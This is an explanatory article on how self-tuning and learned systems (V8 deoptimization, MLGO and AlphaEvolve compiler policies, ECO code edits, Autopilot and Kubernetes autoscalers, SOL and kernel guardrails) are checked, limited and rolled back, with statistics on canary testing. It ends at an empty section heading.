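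Deoptimization began as a debugging aid. *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar, 1992) described a system for the language Self that converted a procedure back to unoptimized form when a programmer wanted to inspect it, while all other code continued to run at full speed. According to a survey by Yee, compiler developers later used the technique mainly to make programs faster.

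This invented function prints each amount in a list and adds it to a total:

```
function printAndAdd(amounts) {
  let total = 0;
  for (const amount of amounts) {
    console.log(amount);
    total = total + amount;
  }
  return total;
}
```

Suppose a shop's website has called the function thousands of times with lists of whole numbers, so V8 has compiled the integer version. The next list is 5, 7 and 2.5. The fast code prints 5 and 7, brings the total to 12 and prints 2.5. Then the check before the addition fails because 2.5 is not an integer.

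V8 can't restart the function, since that would print all three amounts again. It has to switch versions in the middle of the loop:

1. It saves the current values, including the total of 12 and the position in the list.
2. It looks up where the general code expects to find each value and moves it there. The compiler prepared this information when it produced the fast version.
3. It continues the general code at the addition, which gives 14.5.

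When a check fails, V8 has nothing to undo, because everything the fast code did before the check was correct. A wrong guess slows the program but doesn't change its result, provided the compiler has inserted every check the fast code needs. Oracle's Real-Time SPM, by contrast, detects a slow query plan only after running it.

Events outside the function can break some assumptions. For example, the program may redefine another function that the fast code relies on. According to V8's documentation, the engine then marks the dependent code as invalid and exits that code when execution next returns to it.

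An engine could avoid deoptimization by keeping a general route inside the fast code, but this makes the code slower. V8's *Speculative Optimizations for WebAssembly using Deopts and Inlining* measures the difference for WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. A test program that made 200 million calls through a table that could point to different functions took 675 milliseconds when the compiler didn't guess which function would be called, 180 when it guessed and kept a general route, and 90 when it guessed and used deoptimization instead. The general route slows the program because the compiler has to allow for anything that might happen on it when optimizing the surrounding loop. Larger programs gained only 1 to 8 per cent. In the post's example, one deoptimization took 0.082 milliseconds.

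If V8 made the same wrong guess after every failure, it could spend more time compiling and switching than the fast code saved. The general code therefore records the new kind of value before V8 compiles the function again. In the shop's case, the next fast version could use arithmetic that also handles fractions.

V8 records up to four different functions at each place where a program calls functions through a table, and it can prepare fast code for all of them. Once a fifth appears, V8 stops guessing there. V8 therefore tries a broader guess before giving up, whereas BigQuery gives up an optimization after one failure.

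### Learned choices in a frozen compiler

C and C++ programs are usually compiled before release, so the compiler can't observe the run it is optimizing. Profile-guided optimization gives it measurements from earlier runs. Google's AutoFDO collects these measurements by regularly sampling which instructions production machines are executing. The compiler uses the resulting profile in the next build, for example to place frequently used code together. An outdated profile can make the new build slower, but it doesn't change the program's results.

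MLGO uses machine learning to decide when a compiler should inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its code. If a 20-instruction function has only one caller, the compiler can copy it into that caller and delete the original, which saves the instructions for the call. If it has fifty callers, the copies add almost 1,000 instructions. The effect is hard to predict because each copy may allow further simplifications, so compilers rely on rules of thumb that engineers have adjusted over many years.

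*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the inlining heuristic in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, with a neural network. The network only selects which function calls to inline, meaning replace with a copy of the function's code. LLVM's existing code still does the copying, so a bad choice can make the program larger but can't change what it does. With the network, programs were up to 7 per cent smaller than with LLVM's own setting for small size.

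The network learns by compiling a large collection of code repeatedly with different choices. Engineers then freeze it and build it into the compiler. Trofin and colleagues call training during production use an "anti-goal", partly because it would slow compilation. The same source code could also produce different programs on different days. Build systems save time by reusing earlier results for unchanged code, which requires identical output from identical input. An engineer investigating a crash also needs to rebuild the program that crashed. Because the model is fixed, the new compiler can go through the usual tests before release.

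A drawback of freezing a model is that it can't learn from its mistakes in use. If engineers find a regression, they plan to add the case to the training data and retrain the model. If that fails, they plan to look for information the model lacks. For urgent problems, they can more quickly return to an earlier model or use the old heuristic for the affected part of the program.

Some evidence suggests that freezing does little harm when the goal is small programs. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) compared a newly developed inlining rule with the roughly two-year-old neural network that Google was using. Across more than ten production programs, the new rule reduced size by an average of 8.79 per cent and the old network by 8.52 per cent. This result may not hold for speed, which also depends on the processor and on how people use the program.

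### AlphaEvolve

The new rule in *Magellan* came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly edit marked sections of a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the better versions become examples for the next round (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

Google used it to improve Borg, its cluster manager. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if it has idle processors. AlphaEvolve produced a short formula for scoring machines:

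score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so both ratios are 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 GB free, so the ratios are 0.5 and 0.1 and the score is −5.8. A is the better match because the job would use half of each free resource. On B, the job would leave 72 GB of memory free but only 2 processors to use it.

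Borg applies the formula only to machines it has already found able to run the job. A bad formula would therefore waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Google developed the formula on a simulator with past workloads, tested it on more recent ones, and released it to all its data centres. Measurements after the release showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

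AlphaEvolve had more freedom when it rewrote compiler-generated code for attention, a central calculation in language models. Its edits could change the calculation itself, so the evaluator compared every version's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The rewritten code ran the main part of the calculation 32 per cent faster.

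*Magellan* lies between these two cases. AlphaEvolve wrote the inlining rule as ordinary C++ code, and LLVM checks that inlining a call is legal before it runs the rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that any rule that works within the compiler will produce correct programs. This holds only if the rule reads the program LLVM is compiling without changing it. C++ code with access to the compiler's internal data could in principle alter that data, whereas a neural network can only return an answer. However, engineers can read the rule. It has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's handwritten version, although the handwritten version also has to serve goals other than size.

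Speed was a harder target. AlphaEvolve's first attempt at an inlining rule for speed got stuck at 2.4 per cent slower than LLVM's own. Starting from that attempt, a stronger model eventually produced a rule 0.61 per cent faster. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Ananda, Gupta and Grossman (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve how a profile-guided tool arranges code in memory, and gained 0.23 to 1.6 per cent on programs that existing tools had already optimized. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system had become a core part of Google's infrastructure by May 2026. One of its rules cut by 20 per cent the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage.

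### ECO and changes to source code

A compiler may make only changes that are correct in every case the language allows. Programmers often know more than the compiler does. For example, they may know that the program needn't sort a list because nobody relies on its order. ECO, a Google system that edits C++ source code, uses language models to find and make improvements of this kind, so it can't rely on the compiler's guarantees.

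Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe how it works. The system searches Google's past code changes for common inefficiencies and their remedies. It uses measurements from production machines to find functions that consume a lot of processor time, then looks among them for code that resembles a known inefficiency. A language model writes the edit, which has to pass several checks:

- ECO builds the code and runs every test in Google's repository that the edit affects. If the edit fails and the model can't repair it, ECO drops it.
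- The model reviews its own edit against a list of common errors.
- An engineer responsible for the code approves or rejects the edit.
- After release, monitoring tools look for regressions and can roll the change back automatically.

Lin and colleagues traced the outcome of more than 10,000 edits that either avoided copying data unnecessarily, removed repeated lookups in a map (which stores values under keys), or reserved enough memory in advance for a growing list.

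| Outcome | Copies | Maps | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Failed automated validation | 16.1% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 35.8% | 46.6% | 22.9% |
| Released without further discussion | 40.0% | 4.9% | 40.9% |
| Released after discussion or changes | 6.6% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Released, then rolled back | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% |

The small remainder failed for other reasons, such as conflicts with newer code. The rollback percentages are shares of all edits generated, and most of the map edits never reached production. Among edits that did, Google rolled back about 0.3 per cent overall and 0.9 per cent of those to maps, though the map figure represents only two edits. Across all kinds of edit, ECO has released more than 6,400 changes, and Google rolled back less than 0.5 per cent of them.

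Human reviewers rejected about three-quarters of the map edits that had passed automated validation. Some of these rejections were about style. Reviewers also made mistakes, and one replaced a correct edit with a solution that used much more processor time and had to be rolled back. Lin and colleagues used an early model, Gemini Pro 1.0, for their evaluation and have since adopted newer ones, so a current model would probably produce fewer bad edits.

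Like Azure's figure for reverted indexes, the rollback rate leaves out errors that nobody caught. Lin and colleagues give an example of an edit whose error could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a program uses a map to store the lowest price it has seen for each product. The original code stores the new price if the product is missing from the map, and otherwise keeps the lower of the two prices. The edit shortens this code by skipping the check and always storing the lower of the new price and the existing entry. But in C++, looking up a missing product this way creates an entry of 0, so a new product priced at 12 would get a lowest price of 0. A test that used only products already in the map would still pass.

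Correctness tests can also miss a loss of speed. In Lin and colleagues' controlled experiments, some edits built successfully, but the resulting code ran at only 3 per cent of the original speed. Choosing the edit that changed the code least usually avoided such slowdowns.

Meta uses a similar system to repair regressions (Meta, 2026). Its monitoring tool finds thousands of them a week and tries to identify the code change responsible. An AI agent then writes a correction and sends it to the engineer who made that change. Meta prefers this to rollback, which slows its engineers down. But a correction is new code that may contain its own errors, whereas a rollback restores code that has already run in production. Meta doesn't report how many corrections its engineers accept or later reverse.

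### Proving that two versions agree

Tests run a program on selected inputs and can miss an error that occurs on others. Suppose a function takes a whole number x from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and reports whether x + 1 is greater than x. A compiler might replace the calculation with "always true", which is wrong for one input because adding 1 to the largest number in this format gives 0. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the error.

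Translation validation checks all the inputs at once. A tool turns the original and optimized code into logical formulas, then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for any input that makes the two versions disagree in a way the language forbids. In this example, the solver would return 4,294,967,295. If no such input exists, the tool has proved that this particular optimization is correct, without having to prove anything about the compiler as a whole.

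Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* why their tool for LLVM doesn't require the two versions to mean the same thing. Compilers may change what code does where the language leaves the result open. C doesn't define what happens when an ordinary signed integer exceeds its largest value, so if x in the example were one, the compiler could replace the comparison with "always true". Alive2 therefore checks for refinement, meaning that the optimized version does only what the original was allowed to do.

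Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the tool *Alive2* on LLVM's own test suite and found 47 new bugs. LLVM's developers had been using these tests to check the compiler, but the tests alone had not exposed the bugs.

Alive2's proofs have limits too. To keep the formulas manageable, it checks only a fixed number of iterations of each loop, so it can miss an error that appears in a later one. According to its documentation, Alive2 also doesn't support transformations across several functions. This excludes inlining, which is what MLGO's network decides whether to do.

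A tool like Alive2 would also reject some of the edits ECO is designed to make. If ECO replaces a sorted map with an unsorted one, the function may return items in a different order. The edit is correct if no other code depends on that order, but checking the function alone can't establish this. The tool would need to examine all the code that uses the result or have a precise statement of what that code requires.

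### Learning in production or before release

Several of these systems take measurements from production, but only V8 also changes the running program without waiting for a new release.

| System | Source of measurements | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | The running program | During the same run |
| AutoFDO | Production machines | In the program's next build |
| MLGO | Trial compilations | In a new version of the compiler |
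| AlphaEvolve | Simulators and test runs | When engineers release the result |
| ECO | Production machines | After tests, human approval and release |

V8 is therefore fully self-tuning. ECO comes close, but an engineer has to approve every change. MLGO and AlphaEvolve learn before release, though their results run in production.

V8 doesn't need human approval because it can check each guess exactly and quickly. Its guesses are also temporary. When a user closes a web page, V8 can discard the fast code and the observations behind it, and the next visit starts again from general code. ECO's edits stay in the source code until someone removes them, and engineers may write code that depends on them. An agent's edits to its own harness persist in much the same way.

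## How do cluster managers and operating systems limit what a learned controller can do?

V8 can check each guess exactly before acting on it. A cluster manager can't check in advance whether it is giving a job enough memory, because that depends on what the job does next. If a job gets too little memory, the system kills part of the job, whereas too little processor time only slows it down. Any surplus memory sits idle while other jobs need machines.

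Google's cluster manager, Borg, runs each job as a set of tasks, usually identical copies of one program spread over many machines. Every task has a limit on its memory and processor time, which Borg uses to decide which machine the task fits on. Engineers who set these limits by hand tend to set them too high. Google charges teams for what they reserve, but a crashed service usually costs a team more than idle memory does.

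### How Autopilot turns past use into a limit

*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that sets these limits automatically. Jobs it controlled accounted for more than 48 per cent of Google's resource use at the time.

For memory, Autopilot works from each task's highest use in every five-minute period. It gives older records less weight:

weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

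The half-life is 48 hours for memory and 12 hours for processor time, so a memory record from two days ago counts half as much as a new one.

Autopilot then picks a value from the job's recent memory use, based on how well the job tolerates losing a task. If the job tolerates this poorly, Autopilot uses the maximum. For most large jobs it uses the 98th percentile, weighting each record by the memory used so that periods of heavy use count more. It then adds a safety margin of 10 to 15 per cent and applies the highest recommendation from the past hour.

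These rules make limits rise much faster than they fall. In a hypothetical example, every task of a large job has used 4 GB for weeks, and the limit is about 4.5 GB. Use then jumps to 8 GB. After about 45 minutes, the 8 GB records make up more than 2 per cent of the weighted total, and the limit rises to about 9 GB. If use drops back to 4 GB months later, the limit stays at about 9 GB for about 13 days, until the 8 GB records no longer make up more than 2 per cent of the total.

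The delay in lowering a memory limit wastes some memory, but if the limit fell every quiet weekend, tasks would exceed it and be killed when load returned on Monday. Many tasks would survive the 45 minutes before the limit rises, because Autopilot also gives jobs "soft" limits, which a task may exceed while its machine has memory to spare. Autopilot is also slower to remove tasks from a job than to add them. It can add tasks immediately, but for most jobs it waits two or three days before removing any.

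A second version of Autopilot uses machine learning to choose the half-life and margin for each job. It runs many simple models with different values and picks the one with the lowest past penalty. The penalty rises when use exceeds the limit, when reserved memory goes unused and when the limit changes. Autopilot penalizes changes because a task with a higher limit may no longer fit on its machine, and Borg then has to move it or another task.

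Autopilot can use a task's memory usage to calculate how any limit would have worked, unlike the database tuners that have to try a setting to find out how it performs. It can't do this for a task that ran out of memory, because nobody knows how much more the task would have used.

### Autopilot compared with manual limits

Rzadca and colleagues compared 5,000 jobs under each version of Autopilot with 5,000 under each kind of manual limit. A hard limit kills a task as soon as it exceeds the limit. In the last column, a day counts as seriously affected if at least five of a job's tasks or a seventh of them, whichever is more, ran out of memory.

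| How the limit was set | Average share of memory unused | Memory failures per task per day | Seriously affected days, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, fixed rules | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

Autopilot both saved memory and reduced failures, but its machine-learning version killed more tasks than the fixed rules did. Rzadca and colleagues intended this, because most of Google's jobs can lose an occasional task while the others take over its work. A company whose programs tolerate lost tasks less well would have to make the controller weigh failures more heavily.

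The comparison wasn't randomized, and jobs with manual limits may be harder to manage, so the researchers also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot. These jobs' unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines in the month before the switch to 162 in the month after. The number of days on which a job had any memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Almost all of these jobs also moved from hard to soft limits when they switched, which probably explains part of the fall in failures.

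Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often as people do, though a job's limit stays the same on about 70 per cent of days. Frequent changes can make faults harder to trace. One team whose job kept running out of memory blamed Autopilot, and found only weeks later that its own program sometimes wrote to the wrong part of memory.

Before Google relies on a new method for setting limits, engineers simulate it on recorded jobs, then run it in production and log its recommendations without applying them. They look closely at the jobs it handles worst, which has exposed bugs and unintended effects. Next, the method controls a small share of users' jobs in one cluster. If a job fails there, its traffic can move to other clusters. Finally, engineers release the method one cluster at a time, several hours apart, and can roll it back.

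### The limits in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, an open-source cluster manager, has an optional tool called the Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA). A pod is roughly what Borg calls a task. According to Rzadca and colleagues, VPA's method comes directly from Autopilot's fixed rules. Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling*, updated in May 2026, lists five modes that determine how far VPA may act.

| Mode | What VPA does |
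|---|---|
| Off | Calculates recommendations but doesn't apply them |
| Initial | Sets a pod's resources when the pod is created, and never later |
| Recreate | Also evicts running pods, meaning it stops them so that replacements start with new values |
| InPlaceOrRecreate | Changes a running pod if it can, and otherwise evicts it |
| InPlace (alpha) | Changes running pods but never evicts them, and tries again later if a change isn't possible |

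Operators can also set a minimum and maximum for each resource, and VPA stays within them whatever the usage data suggest.

Another setting limits how many of a program's pods VPA may evict at once, by default to at most half. Gardener's *Shoot pod autoscaling best practices*, a guide from a project that manages Kubernetes clusters, gives an example with a stricter limit of 20 per cent. If a program is meant to have ten pods and nine are running, VPA may evict one, which leaves eight, and then has to stop. Operators can also add a "disruption budget", which caps how many of a program's pods may be down because of voluntary changes by any tool.

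VPA is also quicker to add resources than to remove them. After a pod runs out of memory, VPA raises its recommendation by 20 per cent or 100 MiB, whichever is more. It is especially cautious about shrinking pods with little history. After 12 hours of data, a pod's resource request must still exceed three times the calculated upper bound before VPA evicts the pod immediately. Operators can also allow evictions only when a pod needs more resources, but according to the project's *Examples* page, a pod that restarts for another reason can still come back with less.

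A limit on disruption can also block a repair. The blog post *Why VPA ignores single replica pods* (2026) describes a program with only one copy, whose memory limit VPA had cut to about 157 MiB. The program needed more and crashed 192 times in 20 hours. VPA was by then recommending about 301 MiB but never applied it, because by default it doesn't evict pods from programs with fewer than two copies. The rule is meant to keep a program's only copy running, but this copy was already crashing. Disruption budgets can cause the same problem. Kubernetes now has an option that lets tools evict unhealthy pods regardless of the budget, and Gardener recommends it in most cases.

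VPA's fallback can also leave pods short of resources. A separate component inserts the recommended values into each new pod, and if it is down, new pods get whatever values an engineer wrote in the program's configuration. Gardener advises setting those initial values at the 5th percentile of observed use, because VPA will soon raise them. Without VPA to raise them, nearly every pod would have too little reserved. VPA's updater checks that the component is working before it evicts any pods, but it can't prevent an engineer's software release from replacing all the pods during an outage.

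### SOL's checks on data, model and action

Autopilot and VPA work with hours or days of history. Other decisions have to be made in milliseconds, such as lending a customer's idle processor cores to another program and returning them when the customer needs them. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework, designed for Microsoft's Azure cloud, for controllers that learn on the server they manage.

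Engineers can't fully test such a model before release, because it learns from customers' workloads that they haven't seen. SOL instead requires developers to write separate checks for three parts of a controller:

- **Data:** One check examines each reading and discards impossible values before the model can learn from them.
- **Model:** Another regularly measures the model's accuracy. If it is too low, SOL replaces the predictions with cautious defaults. The model keeps learning, so it can recover.
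- **Action:** The last check ignores the model and measures side effects, such as how long customers' programs wait for a processor core. If the wait is too long, the controller returns every borrowed core.

The part of the controller that acts runs separately from the model, much as the simple controller in the Simplex design works without the complex one. Every prediction has an expiry time, and if no fresh prediction arrives, the controller takes a safe default action. Each controller must also have a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server's normal state, even if the controller has crashed. Operators can run this function without knowing how the controller works.

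Wang and colleagues built three controllers. One raises processor speed when a program would benefit, another lends out idle cores, and the third moves rarely used data to slower memory. The researchers then introduced faults on a test server.

| Fault | Without the relevant checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of processor readings are impossible values | Performance falls by 17% | No loss |
| Model always picks the highest speed for a program that is waiting for its disk | 268% more power | 18% more |
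| Model stalls for 30 seconds just as a program finishes its work | 36% more power | 3% more |
| Model learns from readings taken while a customer was using every core | 99th-percentile response time up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |
| A program's memory use keeps changing abruptly | Memory target met 66% of the time | Met 90% of the time |

The fourth fault resembles Autopilot's difficulty with tasks that run out of memory. If a customer's program uses all four available cores, the reading doesn't show whether it needed four or eight. A model that learns from such readings underestimates demand, so SOL's core-lending controller discards those readings.

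The memory test also shows why checking actions isn't enough. With only that check, the server took several minutes to return to its target when the model became inaccurate for a sustained period. When SOL also checked the model, it stopped using the predictions and kept the server on target.

The researchers chose these faults and had written checks for them, so the results don't measure protection against unexpected faults. Wang and colleagues used one server because the controllers on different servers work independently. A test on one server can't show what happens if thousands of controllers make the same choice at once, such as raising processor speed when power is short.

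### Guardrails inside the operating system

The kernel, the core of an operating system, decides which program runs next, what stays in memory and how to read from disks. Researchers have built learned policies for many of these decisions, but kernel developers have been reluctant to use them. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guardrails that developers would write separately from the learned policy. It criticizes SOL for tying its checks to individual controllers, which makes it hard to enforce a goal that several controllers affect, such as giving every program a fair share of processor time.

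Each guardrail states a property that should hold and an action to take if it doesn't. It also specifies when to check, either at regular intervals or whenever the kernel calls a certain function. Software would turn this statement into a monitor that runs in the kernel. The property can concern the model's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system. For example, a developer could require that no program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds. There are four possible actions:

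- **Report** records the violation and the conditions that led to it.
- **Replace** switches to a trusted policy, usually the kernel's existing one.
- **Retrain** updates the model with newer data. This needs protection of its own, because a hostile program could trigger it repeatedly.
- **Deprioritize** lowers the priority of some tasks or ends them to free resources.

Saxena and colleagues tested the idea on LinnOS, a learned policy for storage systems that keep copies of data on several solid-state drives. LinnOS predicts whether a read will be fast or slow. If it predicts a slow read, the system cancels the request and sends it to another drive. The guardrail checks every second what percentage of the reads predicted to be fast were slow. If the figure is above 5 per cent, the guardrail turns the model off and the kernel returns to its default policy. In the test, average read times fell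 after the switch.

The published rule has no condition for turning the model back on, although the paper describes such a fallback as temporary. To detect when the model had recovered, the kernel would have to keep running it and compare its unused predictions with real read times, as SOL does with its models.

The LinnOS test was a preliminary demonstration of one guardrail. The closest later system may be BPFence, from *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026). It translates written policies into monitors that run in the Linux kernel, but the policies concern security rather than learned components. BPFence distinguishes points in the kernel where a monitor can block an action from those where it can only observe one. A guardrail at an observe-only point could report a bad decision but not prevent it. Linux has had its own system for monitoring kernel behaviour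 since version 6.0. It responds to a violation by logging a message or halting the machine, and cannot replace a learned policy with a safe one.

### Controllers that interfere with each other

A controller that works well alone can cause trouble alongside others. Autopilot considers each job separately, but jobs share machines. When it raises one job's limit, the job's tasks may no longer fit on their current machines, and Borg evicts less important tasks to make room. The evicted tasks move to other machines, where they may displace even less important tasks. Google reduced these cascades by drastically cutting the number of priority levels, which left fewer tasks that could displace others.

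Gardener documents a feedback loop between two Kubernetes autoscalers. VPA changes how much processor time each pod reserves, while the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, or HPA, changes the number of pods. HPA often works from utilization, which is a pod's actual use divided by its reservation:

new number of pods = current number × (current utilization / target utilization), rounded up

In a hypothetical example, a program needs 2.4 processors in total and runs on four pods, each of which uses 0.6 and reserves 1. Utilization is 60 per cent, exactly HPA's target. VPA then reduces the reservations to actual use plus its usual 15 per cent margin. This raises utilization to 87 per cent, so HPA adds pods. Each pod then has less to do, and VPA reduces the reservations again.

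| Round | Pods | Use per pod | Reservation set by VPA | Utilization | Pods HPA then asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 87% | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 87% | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 87% | 14 |

The program's workload never changed, and each autoscaler followed its own rule correctly. To avoid needless changes, HPA by default ignores utilization within 10 per cent of the target, as Kubernetes' *KEP-4951* explains. This guardrail doesn't help here because every round puts utilization 45 per cent above the target. A maximum number of pods or a minimum reservation would eventually stop the growth, but by then the program would be running far more pods than it needs.

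Gardener remedies this by having HPA measure actual use instead of utilization. If the target is 0.6 processors per pod, four pods remain the right number however VPA changes the reservations. HPA still affects VPA, but not the reverse, so the loop can't form. Operators can also give the two autoscalers different measures, for example by having HPA respond to requests per second.

Controllers can also coordinate directly. According to Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling*, before VPA resizes a program in Google's cloud service, it notifies the tool that adds machines. That tool can then provide the space before any pod has to stop.

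Guardrails can also interfere with each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system swings back and forth between them. Suppose one kernel guardrail lowers a background program's priority to speed up memory access, and another raises it again because the program has waited too long. Both would be working as specified, but the kernel could alternate between the two violations indefinitely. The researchers leave this as an open problem.

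## How much evidence is needed to keep or reverse a change?

Every decision to keep or reverse a change depends on measurements, which vary even when nothing has changed. A gate can therefore mistakenly keep a change that does harm or brings no benefit (a false acceptance), or remove or reject one that was harmless or useful (a false reversal).

### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a 2 per cent slowdown in a service whose response times have a standard deviation of 50 per cent of their mean. It sends some requests to the changed version and the same number to the old one. A standard formula gives the number of requests each version needs:

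n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (50 / 2)² = 9,800

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so the test reports a difference for 5 per cent of changes that have no effect, half of them as slowdowns and half as speedups. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test detects four out of five real 2 per cent slowdowns. Because the last term is squared, it takes about 39,000 requests per version to detect a 1 per cent slowdown and about 390 to detect a 10 per cent slowdown.

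With 9,800 requests per version, this test reverses a change that appears more than 1.4 per cent slower. Raising the threshold would reverse fewer harmless changes by mistake but keep more that slow the software down.

| Reverse if the measured slowdown exceeds | False reversals of changes with no effect | False acceptances of real 2% slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24% | 2% |
| 1.0% | 8% | 8% |
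| 1.4% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 2.0% | 0.3% | 50% |

To reduce both rates, the team needs more data or less variation. About 27,000 requests per version would bring both down to 1 per cent. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reduces variation in data from a streaming service's canary test by adjusting for known differences between devices, which shortened the test.

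A busy service handles 9,800 requests in seconds, but a nightly report would take almost 27 years to run that many times. But by the same formula, only about four runs per version are needed to detect a doubling of running time, although the formula is only approximate for such small samples. This is why Oracle and Microsoft can catch very bad query plans after a few runs but can't reliably catch slightly bad ones.

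When a query runs too rarely to provide conclusive evidence, the likely error depends on the gate's default. Release systems usually let a change proceed unless they find harm, so a lack of data leads them to accept harmful changes. Azure's index validation keeps a change only if it finds a significant improvement, so a lack of data leads it to reverse helpful ones.

### When small risks add up

A tuner that runs for years makes many decisions. If 1 per cent of the changes it keeps are harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change among 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent.

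The share of bad changes among those kept can also be much higher than the test's error rate. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are real improvements and 90 do nothing. A gate that accepts 80 per cent of the improvements and 5 per cent of the useless changes keeps, on average, 8 improvements and 4.5 useless changes, so more than a third of the changes it keeps are useless.

An error budget limits the total risk. The operators choose a maximum chance, δ, that the gate will ever make a false acceptance, and each test may use only part of it. One way to divide the budget is to allow test number k an error chance of

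δ / (k × (k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares add up to δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + …]. The middle terms cancel, so the sum never exceeds δ. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it also never exceeds δ, however many tests the gate runs.

Later tests need stronger evidence. With δ at 5 per cent and the same service as before, a gate that should detect four out of five real 2 per cent improvements needs these samples:

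| Test | Allowed chance of a false acceptance | Requests per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 9,800 |
| 2nd | 1 in 120 | 13,100 |
| 10th | 1 in 2,200 | 21,600 |
| 200th | 1 in 804,000 | 38,500 |

Testing many candidates causes a related problem, selection bias. If a tuner measures 100 useless candidates and picks the best, the winner will appear on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than no change. In this example, with 9,800 requests per version, that is an apparent 1.8 per cent improvement, enough to pass a 1.4 per cent threshold. The remedy is to measure the winner again on new data, where a useless candidate has no advantage.

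### Looking before the test is over

These calculations assume that the team looks at the results once, after collecting all the data. Engineers usually keep checking so they can stop a bad release sooner, but with standard tests this causes more false alarms. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions and applied standard tests after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. Two common tests, each set to a 5 per cent error rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. Developers at Netflix, where the three worked, had been checking real releases repeatedly in the same way.

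Sequential tests keep the error rate within its limit no matter how often someone checks the results. One kind works like a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets a fifth of what it has on each comparison between the new version and the old. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the new version is no better, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. The gate can check after every bet and accept the change once it has 40 units. Even with no losses, that takes 21 wins.

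Netflix's method puts a margin of error around each version's whole distribution of measurements, wide enough to hold throughout the test. The test stops when the margins no longer overlap at some point in the distribution. It also stops once any difference must be smaller than a tolerance the developers chose. Without this second rule, the test of a harmless change might never end.

In the simulation, this method raised no false alarms. On a real release, it took about 65 seconds to detect a longer wait between pressing play and the start of the video. On another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some devices from playing videos. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous method would have needed at least 30 minutes. But small effects take longer to find with a sequential test. By the paper's formulas, the sequential test's margins after 5,000 measurements are about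 twice as wide as those of a test that checks the data only once.

Changing workloads also make the comparison harder. Both versions run at the same time, so a busy evening affects them equally. But the test for event counts, such as the number of successful starts, assumes that events arrive at a steady rate. Data from rarely used devices come in slowly, so viewing habits may change before the test ends.

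### What an average hides

Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions because two versions can have the same average delay while one has very long delays more often. Longer delays matter most to users whose connections are already slow.

Database averages can mislead in the same way. If 95 per cent of a database's work gets 5 per cent faster and the rest gets 50 per cent slower, the total running time still falls by about 2 per cent. Oracle's automatic indexing therefore judges each statement separately.

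Running more separate tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If a gate runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 64 per cent of harmless changes will fail at least one. Testing each group of users or queries separately also leaves less data for each test.

Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. According to Davidovič and Beyer's *Canary Analysis Service* (2018), it compares the canary with unchanged copies running at the same time and fails the change if any check fails. To limit false alarms, the service learns which checks usually fail for a given program, location and type of request, and ignores those failures. But if engineers keep retrying a harmful release, the service eventually treats the harm as normal. Davidovič and Beyer found that a few measures closely tied to a program's health work much better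 than a large collection of loosely relevant ones.

Kayenta, an open-source tool that Google and Netflix developed, instead combines its results into one score. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, it labels each measure as normal, too high or too low compared with the old version. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour canary, hourly comparisons and a passing score of 95. Because the score combines many measures, a canary can pass despite one false alarm, but also despite one real failure.

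### How Gandalf finds the change to blame

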